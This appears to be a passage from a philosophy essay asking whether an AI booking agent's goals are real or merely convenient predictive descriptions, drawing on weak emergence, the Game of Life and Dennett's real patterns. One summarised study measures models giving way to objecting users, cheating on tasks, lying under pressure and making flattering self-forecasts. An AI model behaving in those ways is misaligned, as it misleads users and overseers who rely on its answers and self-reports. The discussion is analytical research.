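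There is some evidence that prediction becomes easier as models improve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that as models grew larger, the value they placed on a gamble came closer to the average value of its possible results, as it would for an ideal maximiser. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, such as patients who might have kidney disease, and asked 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single degree of belief for each case, then used it to predict the other answers.

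For the most capable models, this one number explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. It put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Predictions remained accurate for question types and domains that the researchers had not used for fitting. Weaker models were much less predictable. The result is good evidence that capable models answer as if they held stable beliefs, but weaker evidence that such predictions take little computation, because the researchers had to run the model several times on a case to predict its answer to another question about that case.

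### Asking the model

Asking a model what it will do would take less work. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models' forecasts of their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including tests of flattery, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. The study used nine language models and ran three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each evaluation covered a range of situations, which in the flattery test were exam subjects. The researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each subject when the user objected, and a good forecast would identify the subjects where this happened most. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

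| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, after seeing the questions, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, after seeing the questions, about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's forecast about itself was no better than its forecast about AI agents in general, and the best predictor did not query the model at all. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, forecast that it would give way to the user 0% of the time in every subject. Larger models were no better at predicting their own behaviour. The one reliable effect of asking about "you" was to make the forecasts more flattering. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it predict that behaviour but also changed it, so the forecasts partly described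 the model as it had been before training.

The average behaviour of other models predicts a model's behaviour well only where models resemble one another. Models largely agree on which exam subjects are hard, but they differ much more in how they act as agents that must follow a company's rules, which is closer to the booking agent's situation. On one of the two evaluations of this kind, the correlation with other models' behaviour was −0.09, and none of the fifteen methods Blandfort and Pawar tried achieved a correlation above 0.24.

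An earlier experiment had seemed more favourable to self-knowledge. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and these models did so better than other models trained for the same task. Critics replied that a model predicts similar models better, and that every model is most similar to itself. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five models tried to predict how another model's output would change if its input were different, and reading that model's own explanation didn't improve their predictions. After the researchers trained the model to explain itself, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

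### Rewording and changes of context

A goal-level description is useful only if the goal stays the same when irrelevant details change. Researchers have found many cases in which such details change a language model's apparent preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare every pair among 50 items. In one set of comparisons, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman. No single ranking produces this pattern, even with random errors added.

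The inconsistency persisted when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and the order of the options fixed, and it also appeared in factual questions, such as which of two cities has more people. They suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings and that each answer comes from one of them. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking. For some models and topics, a single ranking was enough. Gemma 4 31B, for example, consistently protected children and pregnant women in the car dilemmas. The rankings are statistical constructions, and nobody has yet found anything inside the models that corresponds to them. Like the triangle that changed balloons, a model with several rankings fits a goal-level description if the observer allows enough goals. But the predictor doesn't know in advance which ranking any one answer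 will come from.

Small cues in the context also affect a model's choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version of a product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised it by 36%. People respond to such cues in the same direction, so a predictor who knows about the effect can allow for it, but the forecast then relies on psychology as well as on the goal.

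Reordering or relabeling the options should not change a model's choice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports how 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options when the options were reordered or relabeled. Most models were almost perfectly consistent under new labels at some time horizons and less so at others. For Claude models, the effect of order was strongest at horizons of 20 to 50 years. If a model's choice depends on which option comes first, that choice does not reveal a preference about the future.

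Instability can also affect a goal that a user has supplied. Some agents put numbers on a person's wishes by asking a language model how much the person would pay for each item. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such numbers are consistent. If a model estimates that someone would pay €50 for one item and €30 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay €20 to swap the second for the first. They concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the estimates. If an agent relies on such estimates, its choice depends on which question it puts to the model, so knowing that it will do what the user prefers is not enough to predict that choice.

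### Which forecasts remain cheap

The premise holds only for predicting outcomes, and only for systems with stated goals and options that are easy to compare. In these cases the forecast takes almost no computation, and the error depends mainly on how competent the system is. The error is negligible for the chess program against an amateur, but a forecast of success would have been wrong for more than a third of the tasks in *WebArena-Pro*, even for the best agents. If nobody has stated the goal, someone has to fit one, which takes extra work. The fitted preferences may be wrong on only about 6% of choices like those they were fitted to, yet be useless for predicting how hard the model will work. Goals alone rarely make it possible to predict the next move in a hard problem with little computation.

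Even where predicting an agent from its goals takes little computation, another description may serve the same purpose. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, predicted whether unfamiliar bargaining agents would accept an offer and what they would offer next. Their statistical model learned from about 197,000 decisions by 13 language models, plus up to 16 earlier games by the agent being predicted. Its inputs were the state of the game, the dialogue, and the internal activity of a small language model that read both. It contained no explicit estimate of the agent's goals. On 91 agents built by student teams and not seen in training, it was more accurate than a large language model prompted directly for a forecast. Including the small model's internal activity reduced the error in predicted bargaining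 offers by 14%.

This counts against the extra claim the argument needs, that no other kind of description would give the same forecast with a similar amount of computation. But the state of the game includes the players' incentives, where these are public, so the statistical model may have learned something equivalent to a goal. The model also works only for the types of game in its training data. Someone who knows that the booking agent is looking for the cheapest ticket can forecast what it will do on an airline website that neither of them has visited.

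## Does unpredictability make a higher level autonomous? The weak emergence debate

The argument's third premise is that a description is autonomous if no predictor can replace it. Suppose that goals were irreplaceable in this way, so that nobody could predict which ticket the booking agent will buy without thinking of it as wanting a cheap one. It would still be an open question whether this was a fact about the agent itself or only about its predictors. Philosophers have asked the same question about traffic jams, living things and patterns in cellular automata, and much of their discussion concerns Mark Bedau's idea of weak emergence.

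### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

Bedau distinguishes three kinds of emergence. A property is nominally emergent if a whole can have it but its parts cannot. A cup of water is fluid and transparent, but a single water molecule can be neither. Many properties that are easy to explain meet this condition. A point has no shape, but if we know that all the points of a figure are equally far from one centre, we can immediately infer that the figure is a circle.

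A strongly emergent property depends on the parts but has causal powers that the powers of the parts do not explain. Some philosophers think consciousness is strongly emergent. Bedau accepts that strong emergence is possible but finds no evidence that it plays any role in current science.

Weak emergence lies between the two. Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) presents it as an "innocent" form of emergence, common in the study of complex systems. Weakly emergent properties follow from the low-level facts, including outside influences and chance events, but can be derived from them only by simulation. Simulating a system means working out each part's next state from its surroundings, and repeating this for every step. A natural system simulates itself in this sense by running, so the definition does not require a computer.

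Strictly, a property is weakly emergent only if there is no shortcut, not even an undiscovered one. Bedau also allows for degrees, and a looser notion covers properties that have a shortcut in principle but that people have to simulate in practice. We can be fairly confident that the looser notion applies to the booking agent, but we do not know whether the strict one does.

### Six gliders from two sources

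Bedau takes most of his examples from the Game of Life, an automaton devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell of an unlimited square grid is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A square of four living cells never changes. A line of three flips back and forth between vertical and horizontal. A five-cell pattern, the glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal, and a larger pattern, the glider gun, keeps producing gliders.

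Some small patterns are much harder to follow. The R pentomino, five living cells roughly in the shape of an R, spreads and scatters debris for 1,103 steps. After that, only unchanging and flipping patterns remain in a region of 51 by 109 cells, apart from a few gliders that fly off. According to Bedau, the only way to find out whether the pattern would grow forever was to run it, so he counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent.

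He then compares two configurations that each send six evenly spaced gliders along a diagonal. One is an irregular collection of debris and churning "muck" that happens to emit them. The other is a glider gun, which releases a glider every 46 steps. In both cases, the histories of the individual cells together explain the stream. Bedau says this explanation is complete for the muck. The muck's stream is a mere effect of where the living cells happened to be, and its autonomy is only epistemic.

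The gun is different because guns always produce such streams. If something had destroyed the first six gliders, the gun would have sent out more. A gun with a quite different arrangement of cells could have produced the same kind of stream in its place. The higher-level explanation would still have been true if the cell histories had been different, so Bedau concludes that its autonomy is ontological. The same is true of the transit strike, since the office workers would have been late whichever cars had filled the road.

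The contrast between the gun and the muck reflects a real difference, though one could object that it is partly a matter of words. All guns of this kind return to their starting arrangement with one more glider on its way, and this shared feature explains the stream. The configurations of muck that emit exactly six gliders need have nothing in common except that they do so. But a pattern is robust only relative to some range of changes. Bedau says that the stream would have survived any change that left a suitable gun in place, but the muck would also have emitted its gliders after any change that left the relevant muck in place. And altering a single cell inside a gun can wreck it.

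The gun differs from the muck in its robustness, and the difficulty of prediction has little to do with it. If anything, the gun is easier to predict, because it allows a shortcut that the muck does not. An observer who has simulated the gun for 46 steps and seen it return to its starting arrangement can work out that it will have released its thousandth glider by step 46,000, without simulating the other 45,954 steps.

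In 2-2 Life, a variant of the automaton, a cell is alive at the next step exactly when two of its neighbours are alive now. Nearly every starting pattern grows into an ever-changing "slime" that spreads without limit, and altering the start gives a different slime that spreads just as well. One can therefore predict the spreading without any calculation. Bedau still counts it as weakly emergent, because people learned that the slime spreads by watching many runs, much as they learn that rocks break windows, and not by deriving it from the rule. If somebody did derive it from the rule in a few lines, then by Bedau's definition the spreading would never have been weakly emergent, though it would be just as robust as before.

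### What counts as a simulation

Weak emergence could be objective even though "derivable only by simulation" sounds like a remark about what people can do. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, quotes a defence from the philosopher Alan Baker. An irrational number is one that nobody can express as a ratio of two whole numbers, yet the definition does not depend on anyone's skill at arithmetic. The same could be true of weak emergence, provided that we can define simulation without mentioning the person who carries it out.

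This is difficult because simulating a process requires choosing its parts and steps. Bedau accepts that the division into a lower and a higher level "shifts with our interests". In the Game of Life, single cells and single ticks are the obvious units, but someone could write a rule that covers two ticks at once and follow the R pentomino in 552 steps instead of 1,103. A language model has no obvious unit, since a step could be a multiplication, a layer or a token. If the steps are large enough, the whole run is a single step, and simulating the process is no different from using a shortcut.

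The R pentomino also shows that simulation alone is rarely enough. Running the pattern for 1,103 steps reveals which small patterns are left. To conclude that growth has stopped forever, one must also reason that squares stay as they are, lines of three keep flipping, and the escaping gliders will not collide with anything. This reasoning is a short proof about infinitely many steps, which no simulation could replace.

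One response is to measure how much simulation a property requires and to count it as more emergent the more it requires. Paul Hovda defined the amount of simulation needed to derive a fact. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, calls this the most precise definition of such amounts he knows, although he does not commit to it. According to *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022), Hovda acknowledged that the amount may depend on the formal language and on how one counts steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that the measure partly reflects the theorist's choices and cannot compare phenomena that different sciences describe in different languages.

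Complexity theory partly solves this problem. Ordinary models of computation can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so whether the work grows polynomially or exponentially does not depend on the choice of language. This allows comparisons between families of problems that grow in size. But a single booking session has no growth rate, so Hovda's number for it remains partly a matter of convention.

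### Processes, patterns and randomness

Most philosophers have looked for emergence in the relation between a whole and its parts. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, argues that this makes far too many properties emergent, because by one careful test almost none except mass is just the sum of what the parts contribute. He proposes instead that emergence belongs to processes, and that a process is emergent if there is no quicker way to reach its outcome than running it.

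Huneman uses a theorem by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis to show that this does not depend on anyone's abilities. The theorem concerns many identical machines, each with a few possible states. At every tick they all receive the same input, 0 or 1, which depends on how many machines are in each state. If the rule for the input treats all states alike, such as "0 if every state has the same number of machines, otherwise 1", one can predict the system in polynomial time. If the rule singles out particular states, such as "0 if most machines are in state 3", the prediction problem is PSPACE-complete in general, and there seems to be no better method than simulation. The two systems can consist of the same machines and differ only in the rule.

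Huneman adds that the difference would remain even if P equalled NP, because PSPACE is strictly larger than NP. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger but have not proved it. If PSPACE equalled P, both problems would have polynomial methods and his distinction would disappear. His criterion would still be objective, in that it does not depend on an observer's abilities, but fewer processes might satisfy it than he supposes.

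A row of cells that alternate between 1 and 0 will blink if a rule makes each cell switch at every step. To know its state at step n, we only have to check whether n is odd or even, so on his account the process is not emergent. Huneman points out that the same blinking pattern can appear at the end of a model in which simulated people imitate their neighbours and local norms develop. He thinks that process may well be emergent.

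A short script can book a flight by sorting the fares and clicking the lowest, while a large network might reach the same ticket after a thousand forward passes. On Huneman's account, only the network's process could be emergent, but "it picks the cheapest ticket" describes both equally well. The emergence of a process therefore cannot show that a goal-level description of it is autonomous, because the same description may fit a process that is not emergent.

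Huneman's criterion can also be satisfied by processes that generate noise, because some automata can compute anything, including long strings of digits without any order. He suggests distinguishing these processes from ones that generate structure by filtering an automaton's history into regular regions and the moving boundaries between them, which behave like colliding particles.

Berenstain proposes a simpler remedy for the same problem in Bedau's account. A weakly emergent state must be algorithmically compressible as well as derivable only by simulation. A state is compressible if some description of it is shorter than a list of all its cells. Berenstain's example is a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. A full list takes 144 bits, and Berenstain counts 29 bits for a list of just the black cells. That allows one bit per black cell, but identifying one cell among 144 takes eight bits,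 so the list of black cells is longer than the full list. One can instead number every possible arrangement of 28 black cells and give the number of the actual one. This takes about 107 bits, including the count of black cells, so the grid is still compressible.

The requirement excludes less than Berenstain intends. The muck's six gliders form a very regular pattern, which we can describe by giving one glider, the spacing and the number six. They pass the test just as the gun's gliders do, since the two streams look the same. Berenstain's measure, Kolmogorov complexity, also causes a problem. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a pattern, and Huneman observes that the rule of an automaton is itself a short program. A million cells that look completely disordered are highly compressible by this measure if they grew from a single black cell, because the program needs only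 the rule, the start and the number of steps.

Berenstain also borrows from Ladyman and Ross the condition that a real pattern must support predictions about cases not yet observed. This condition separates the two streams, because someone who has seen six gliders leave the gun can rightly expect a seventh, while someone who has seen six leave the muck cannot. But the condition is close to Bedau's robustness, and it excludes the muck, whereas compressibility does not.

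### Does autonomy need new causes?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim posed a harder problem for emergence, about causes, which Bedau answers using the glider gun. One cell in the path of the gliders comes alive whenever a glider reaches it, stays alive for four steps, and is then dead for 42. The gun seems to cause this rhythm, but the cell's neighbours already determine its state at each step. If the gun were a further cause, it would apparently be either redundant or in conflict with the rule. Kim also found it hard to see how something could act on the conditions it depends on.

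Bedau replies that the gun consists of cells, and that its causal influence is just theirs combined over space and time. The gun and the cells are therefore not competing causes, just as a wave and its water are not competing causes of a sandcastle's collapse. The causation is also not circular, because the gun affects what cells do later but cannot alter the cells that make it up now.

This reply preserves the gun's influence, but only as the influence of the cells. Anyone who reserves the word "ontological" for irreducible causal powers will therefore call even the gun's autonomy epistemological, as Bedau expects some philosophers to do. Wilson likewise requires causal autonomy. Bedau thinks this standard classes too much as merely epistemological. He compares a world in which biology and economics reduce to physics with one in which they do not, and says that the two would differ in more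 than what people know.

The dispute is largely about what "autonomy" should mean. If ontological autonomy means that a description captures structure that exists regardless of the observer, a robust regularity has it without any new causal powers. If it means having new causal powers, neither the gun nor the booking agent qualifies on the evidence discussed here, and the amount of computation needed to predict them would not change that. *Computational Models of Emergent Properties* (2008) similarly argues that computational models can explain particular cases of emergence but do not clarify the metaphysics of emergence in general.

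Berenstain defends the opposite view, that limits on derivation can themselves be metaphysical. Cantor proved that nobody can pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers, and we do not attribute this to the limits of our minds. Berenstain argues that if no possible observer can derive a system's state without simulating it, a fact about the world probably explains why.

That inference is reasonable. But just as Cantor's theorem is about two collections of numbers, a theorem that some process has no shortcut would be about the process and the computations that reach its outcome. It would hold for the muck as much as for the gun, and it would not imply that any goal, gun or other higher-level structure exists. There is also no such theorem for the booking agent.

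### Tabatabaei Ghomi's dilemma

Tabatabaei Ghomi disputes the preceding step, arguing that irreducibility doesn't make a system unpredictable in the ordinary sense. He considers several exact definitions of irreducibility and finds that each rules out a forecast only if the forecast must cover every case, reach indefinitely far ahead, or be perfectly precise. Scientists never predict to that standard, yet they count many things as predictable.

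Prediction comes in degrees, which Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates with the Brier score, introduced by the meteorologist Glenn Brier to grade weather forecasts. For each occasion, one takes the probability the forecaster gave to each possible outcome, subtracts 1 if that outcome happened, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares for each occasion, averaged over all occasions. With two outcomes, it runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for one who is always certain and always wrong. He compares four forecasters over ten days on which it always rains.

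| Forecaster | Forecasts that named rain | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Cautious | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.48 |
| Bold | 6 of 10 | 90% | 0.66 |
| Demon | 0 of 10 | 100% | 2 |

On a day when Cautious names rain, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. On a day when Cautious names sun, they are 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Six days of the first kind and four of the second average 0.48. Bold makes the same calls but is too sure of them, and so scores worse than someone who always says 50%, who would score 0.5.

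Forecasts of an agent's success can be scored on the same scale. The best agents on *WebArena-Pro* succeed 62.3% of the time. Someone who always predicted success with complete certainty would score about 0.75, and someone who always predicted it with 62.3% confidence would score about 0.47. Neither forecast is perfect or worthless. A theorem that rules out only a score of exactly zero would leave every other score possible.

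Tabatabaei Ghomi uses this to build a dilemma for Bedau. Suppose "unpredictable" means that nobody can predict the system with complete accuracy except by running it. Because measurements are noisy and computers round their numbers, no physical system has ever been predicted with complete accuracy, so every natural phenomenon is emergent and the concept distinguishes nothing. If a good approximate forecast is enough, however, irreducibility no longer guarantees that the system is unpredictable. His example is the ball in a pinball machine. Nobody has a formula that gives the ball's position at any time, as there is for an ideal pendulum, but irreducibility could not rule out that a gifted player predicts the ball extremely well.

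Bedau can answer the charge of triviality for software. His definition assumes complete knowledge of the low-level facts, which we never have for the weather but do have for an automaton or a network whose weights are public. Even if the standard of perfect accuracy doesn't distinguish one storm from another, it does distinguish some digital systems from others, because no shortcut as large as the hat rule's can work for all the rows that encode computations in Rule 110.

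A laxer standard does not always make prediction easy, either. Searches for coarse-grained versions of automata found none for Rule 30, and found a simple one for Rule 110 only by ignoring everything of interest, although Tabatabaei Ghomi writes that irreducibility disappears once we take a coarse-grained view. Many NP-hard problems have quick approximate solutions, as he also notes, but others do not. For example, finding the largest group of people in a social network who all know one another is NP-hard even if we would settle for a group a hundredth of that size. An approximate forecast can therefore be provably hard, under the usual assumptions, but Tabatabaei Ghomi is right that the irreducibility of the exact process does not prove that it is. That requires a proof about the approximate question itself.

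According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, Huneman holds that interesting cases of emergence combine an unpredictable lower level with stable regularities higher up. Tabatabaei Ghomi considers three readings of the unpredictability condition. If the lower level has to be unpredictable in the ordinary sense, irreducibility cannot guarantee it. If it only has to be unpredictable to perfect accuracy, all natural phenomena meet the condition. The third reading treats a system as more emergent the more one must coarse-grain it to make it predictable. He finds this reading the most promising but doubts that anyone can make it precise without bringing in the observer's aims.

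Huneman could accept much of this and keep the regularities. The fact that a system's coarse behaviour is stable while its details vary would still be informative, whether or not the details are irreducible. Bedau has the same option, because his distinction between the gun and the muck does not depend on either being unpredictable. Both would then have to give up the claim that computational irreducibility makes the higher level autonomous.

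### Separating difficulty from robustness

If difficulty of prediction and robustness are independent, all four combinations should occur. The rows of this table show whether one can predict the behaviour from the parts with much less computation than running the system takes. The columns show whether the behaviour would persist if the details were different.

| | Robust regularity | No robust regularity |
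|---|---|---|
| **Feasible from the parts** | A thermostat keeps a room near 20 °C. A glider gun releases a glider every 46 steps. | A clock that someone has knocked runs exactly four minutes late. |
| **No feasible shortcut known** | Slime spreads in 2-2 Life. A network buys the cheapest ticket on many different pages. | Muck emits six gliders. A pseudorandom generator's millionth number is odd. A network buys a ticket that it would not have bought if the page had shown a different advertisement. |

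A thermostat is easy to understand from its parts, which are a sensor, a switch and a heater. If someone opens a window or the sun comes out, the room returns to about 20 °C, because the device responds to the temperature regardless of what changed it. The statement that it keeps the room at 20 °C describes a structure that exists for every observer, even one who could easily do without that statement. A clock that is four minutes late because of a knock is just as easy to predict, but the size of its error depends on that particular knock, and a slightly harder one would have made it five minutes late.

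The pseudorandom generator is a program that starts with a secret number and repeatedly squares it, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number N. Starting from 2 with N = 77, for example, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9 and then 4 again. With a large enough N, the sequence looks random and takes a very long time to repeat. Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can calculate the millionth remainder directly, but the only known method for everyone else is to do a million squarings. The only explanation for whether the result is odd is that calculation, and a different starting number would change the answer about half the time.

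Under the ontological reading of "autonomous", the entries at the bottom right are counterexamples to the third premise. Nobody knows how to predict them without running the process, and even if someone proved this impossible, the higher-level fact would still hold only because of the particular details. The thermostat is a counterexample to the converse, since its regularity is autonomous even though its parts are easy to follow. Under the epistemic reading the premise is true, but only because "autonomous" then means "no predictor can do without it".

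The neural network appears twice in the bottom row because we can't tell which column it belongs in just from knowing that it is hard to predict from its weights.

### Testing a network's apparent goal

One can test whether a booking agent's "goal" resembles the gun or the muck by changing the details and seeing what happens. Which details to change depends on the claims in the agent-level description.

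The simplest test is to repeat the same request with different random seeds, so that the software draws different tokens. If the agent takes different routes through the site but buys the same ticket in 98 runs out of 100, the outcome does not depend on one particular sequence of draws. But this is weak evidence for a goal, because an agent that had memorised a response to that exact page would do just as well.

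Changing the wording and the page makes the test harder. The tester can translate the request, rearrange the fares, swap the advertisements and use another airline's site. The experiments on language models' preferences give reason to expect failures, since reordering the options or mentioning a gift card often changed a choice. If the agent passes 300 varied trials without an error, a true failure rate above 1% becomes unlikely, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty. That estimate covers only the kinds of variation in the trials, so it doesn't apply to a site that shows all its prices as images if the trials included no such site.

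Interfering during the run is a closer parallel to destroying the first six gliders. The tester can make the search button fail, move the lowest fare to the second page, or return the agent to the home page halfway through. If the agent still gets the cheapest ticket by another route, the goal explains something that no single sequence of clicks does.

Persistence is not enough, because a goal should also make a difference. The traffic would have flowed if the strike had ended and the number of cars had dropped below the critical level. Similarly, an agent that wants the cheapest ticket should choose differently when another fare becomes the cheapest or when the user asks for the earliest arrival. An agent that always clicks the top result on a site that sorts fares by price will buy the cheapest ticket however the advertisements change. But if the sorting order changes, it will still click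 the top result even when another ticket is cheaper, which shows that it was not choosing by price.

A rule such as "choose the smallest number on the page" is harder to detect, because it still picks the cheapest ticket when the page is reordered or translated, or when fares change. To separate the rule from the goal, the tester could add a €15 baggage fee to the fare with the lowest headline price, so that another ticket is cheaper overall. If the agent still chooses the smallest number, it has a robust regularity at a higher level than its weights, but the agent-level description describes that regularity incorrectly. Robustness can thus show that some higher-level structure exists without showing that the structure is a goal.

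It also helps to know which few features a regularity depends on. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* gives the example of Thomas Schelling's models of segregated neighbourhoods, where simulated residents need only recognise their neighbours' social class and prefer their own for segregated areas to form, and most other details make no difference. A tester who finds that an agent's choice depends almost entirely on total price learns more than one who finds only that the choice is hard to disturb.

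Finally, developers could train several networks from different random starting weights, or on the same examples in a different order. If all the networks seek the cheapest ticket, the goal is a regular result of the training process, much as nearly every start in 2-2 Life leads to slime. If only one does, that network may still pursue the goal through every change of wording and every interruption. The goal would then be robust in that network, even though the network acquired it by chance in training.

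## Whether the answer depends on how much the observer can compute

A tester can rearrange a web page and check whether a booking agent still finds the cheapest ticket without knowing how hard the agent is to predict. But perhaps we speak of the agent's goals only because we can't follow its billions of operations. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to say that it wants the room to be warm, and a predictor who could simulate any network instantly might not need to speak of goals either. If a system is an agent only to predictors who can't simulate it, fewer systems will count as agents as computers improve.

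### The lectern and the Martians

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that to be a believer in the fullest sense is to be reliably predictable, over a wide range of cases, from what he calls the intentional stance. To predict a system from this stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly.

This seems to count too many things as having beliefs. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs to fit, so we learned nothing new. With people, animals and computers, attributing beliefs and desires is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

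*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* sets out an objection to that reply. If a system has beliefs only when we need the method to predict it, then whether it has beliefs depends on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated this with imagined Martians who find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. By tracking every particle on Wall Street, they predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead without treating anyone as having beliefs.

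Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, even those of a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see this would have missed a real pattern, like someone who examines one spark plug and doesn't realise that many other devices would work in the same socket.

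Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian, who both hear Mrs Gardner's side of a phone call in her kitchen. Someone is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human knows nothing about the junction, so her success would look like magic to anyone without the idea of a goal. Dennett admits a flaw in the story: a Martian who bets against a human already treats her as having beliefs, and so has the idea of an agent. But the Martian could still predict the car without that idea.

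Dennett's answers about the lectern and the stockbroker rest on different grounds. According to him, the lectern has no beliefs because we can predict it without them, which is a fact about what we can do. The broker's order is a real pattern because other movements would have had the same result. This kind of robustness, which also distinguishes a glider gun from debris that happens to emit gliders, does not depend on how fast anyone's computer is.

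### A description shorter than the bit map

Ten years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a more exact test. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, which lists every data point separately, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Berenstain takes from this test the requirement that emergent states be compressible. Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars, but random errors have spoiled some of the dots. The bit map takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, one can send the short rule for the bars and list the exceptions at ten bits each. If a quarter are wrong, the best code needs about 730 bits. If half are wrong, the picture is noise, and no code saves anything on average.

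This test measures how long a description is but not how much work it takes to use, and Dennett's main example depends on that work. The Game of Life can contain a universal machine, so some vast arrangement of cells could play chess against itself. An observer who recognises the chess player can guess its next move and use it to predict which gliders will come out. Otherwise she would have to update a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. If only length counted, the rule and the starting cells would already be a complete description of everything that follows, with no mention of chess. A Martian who can update trillions of cells without effort saves no work by recognising the chess player.

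One can therefore object that a being with no need to compress loses nothing by ignoring patterns. Goals would then resemble probabilities as Pierre-Simon Laplace understood them. Laplace imagined an intellect that calculates the entire future from the present state of the world. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) points out that he went on to say that a molecule of air follows as regular a path as a planet, and that only our ignorance makes them seem different. On this view, we use goals because we compute too slowly to do without them, much as we use probabilities because we are ignorant. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's sketch of a similar view, which he saw gaining ground among philosophers. It holds that beliefs do not strictly exist, but that in practice we can't do without talking about them.

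This objection has a good reply. An animal seeks food in various ways, in response to many different sights and smells. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* observes that no single chemical explanation covers exactly these cases, while "it wants food and does what it thinks will get it" covers them all. Wallace (2024) adds in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* that aliens who predicted a person atom by atom would still be missing something if they didn't know about the much simpler predictions available.

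The first section left open whether a being with unlimited computing power that computes every alternative has done without the higher-level description or rediscovered it. The stockbroker example suggests that the being has rediscovered the description. If it found that the market reacted the same way to other fingers and other phones, it would know the pattern, whatever it called it, and would differ from us only in not needing to rely on it.

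Wallace also shows that the objection, if it worked, would count against fluids and molecules too. A sealed box of water contains about 10²⁴ molecules, and a full description of their positions and velocities takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Physicists usually describe the water as a continuous fluid instead, by its density, pressure and temperature at each place. If the fluid is only a convenient fiction because the molecules could replace it, then the molecules are a fiction too, since quantum fields could replace them, and the Martians who track "every particle" would also be using patterns. The best theory of those fields is in turn an approximation to something that nobody has yet worked out.

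On Wallace's account, a mathematical result justifies describing molecules as a fluid. Given some assumptions about the starting state, the laws for molecules imply that a small set of quantities approximately follows its own equations. This closure is a property of the physical system, so it holds for Martians as much as for us. Convenience affects only how we describe it, for example whether we treat density or mass as the basic property. Nobody has derived from the booking agent's weights that its goals and beliefs follow their own laws, and Wallace himself is cautious about extending his conclusions beyond physics.

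Dennett does leave the choice between patterns to the observer. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so she makes fewer mistakes but has to calculate more. Both make money. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much errors and calculation cost the bettor. He extends this to people. Two friends of a woman called Ella may each predict her behaviour well using different accounts of what she believes and wants, yet disagree about whether she will kill herself. He argues that even if she does, there may be no deeper fact that makes one friend's account the true one.

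### Patterns that extend to new cases

This freedom to choose troubles philosophers who want patterns to be real regardless of anyone's interests. Berenstain thinks it pulls Dennett back towards treating patterns as mere tools, and prefers the stricter criterion in James Ladyman and Don Ross's *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). Under that criterion, a real pattern must be projectible from at least one physically possible perspective, as the gun's gliders are and the muck's are not. Its description must also be shorter than the bit map, and from some such perspective there must be an aspect of the world that one cannot track without the pattern.

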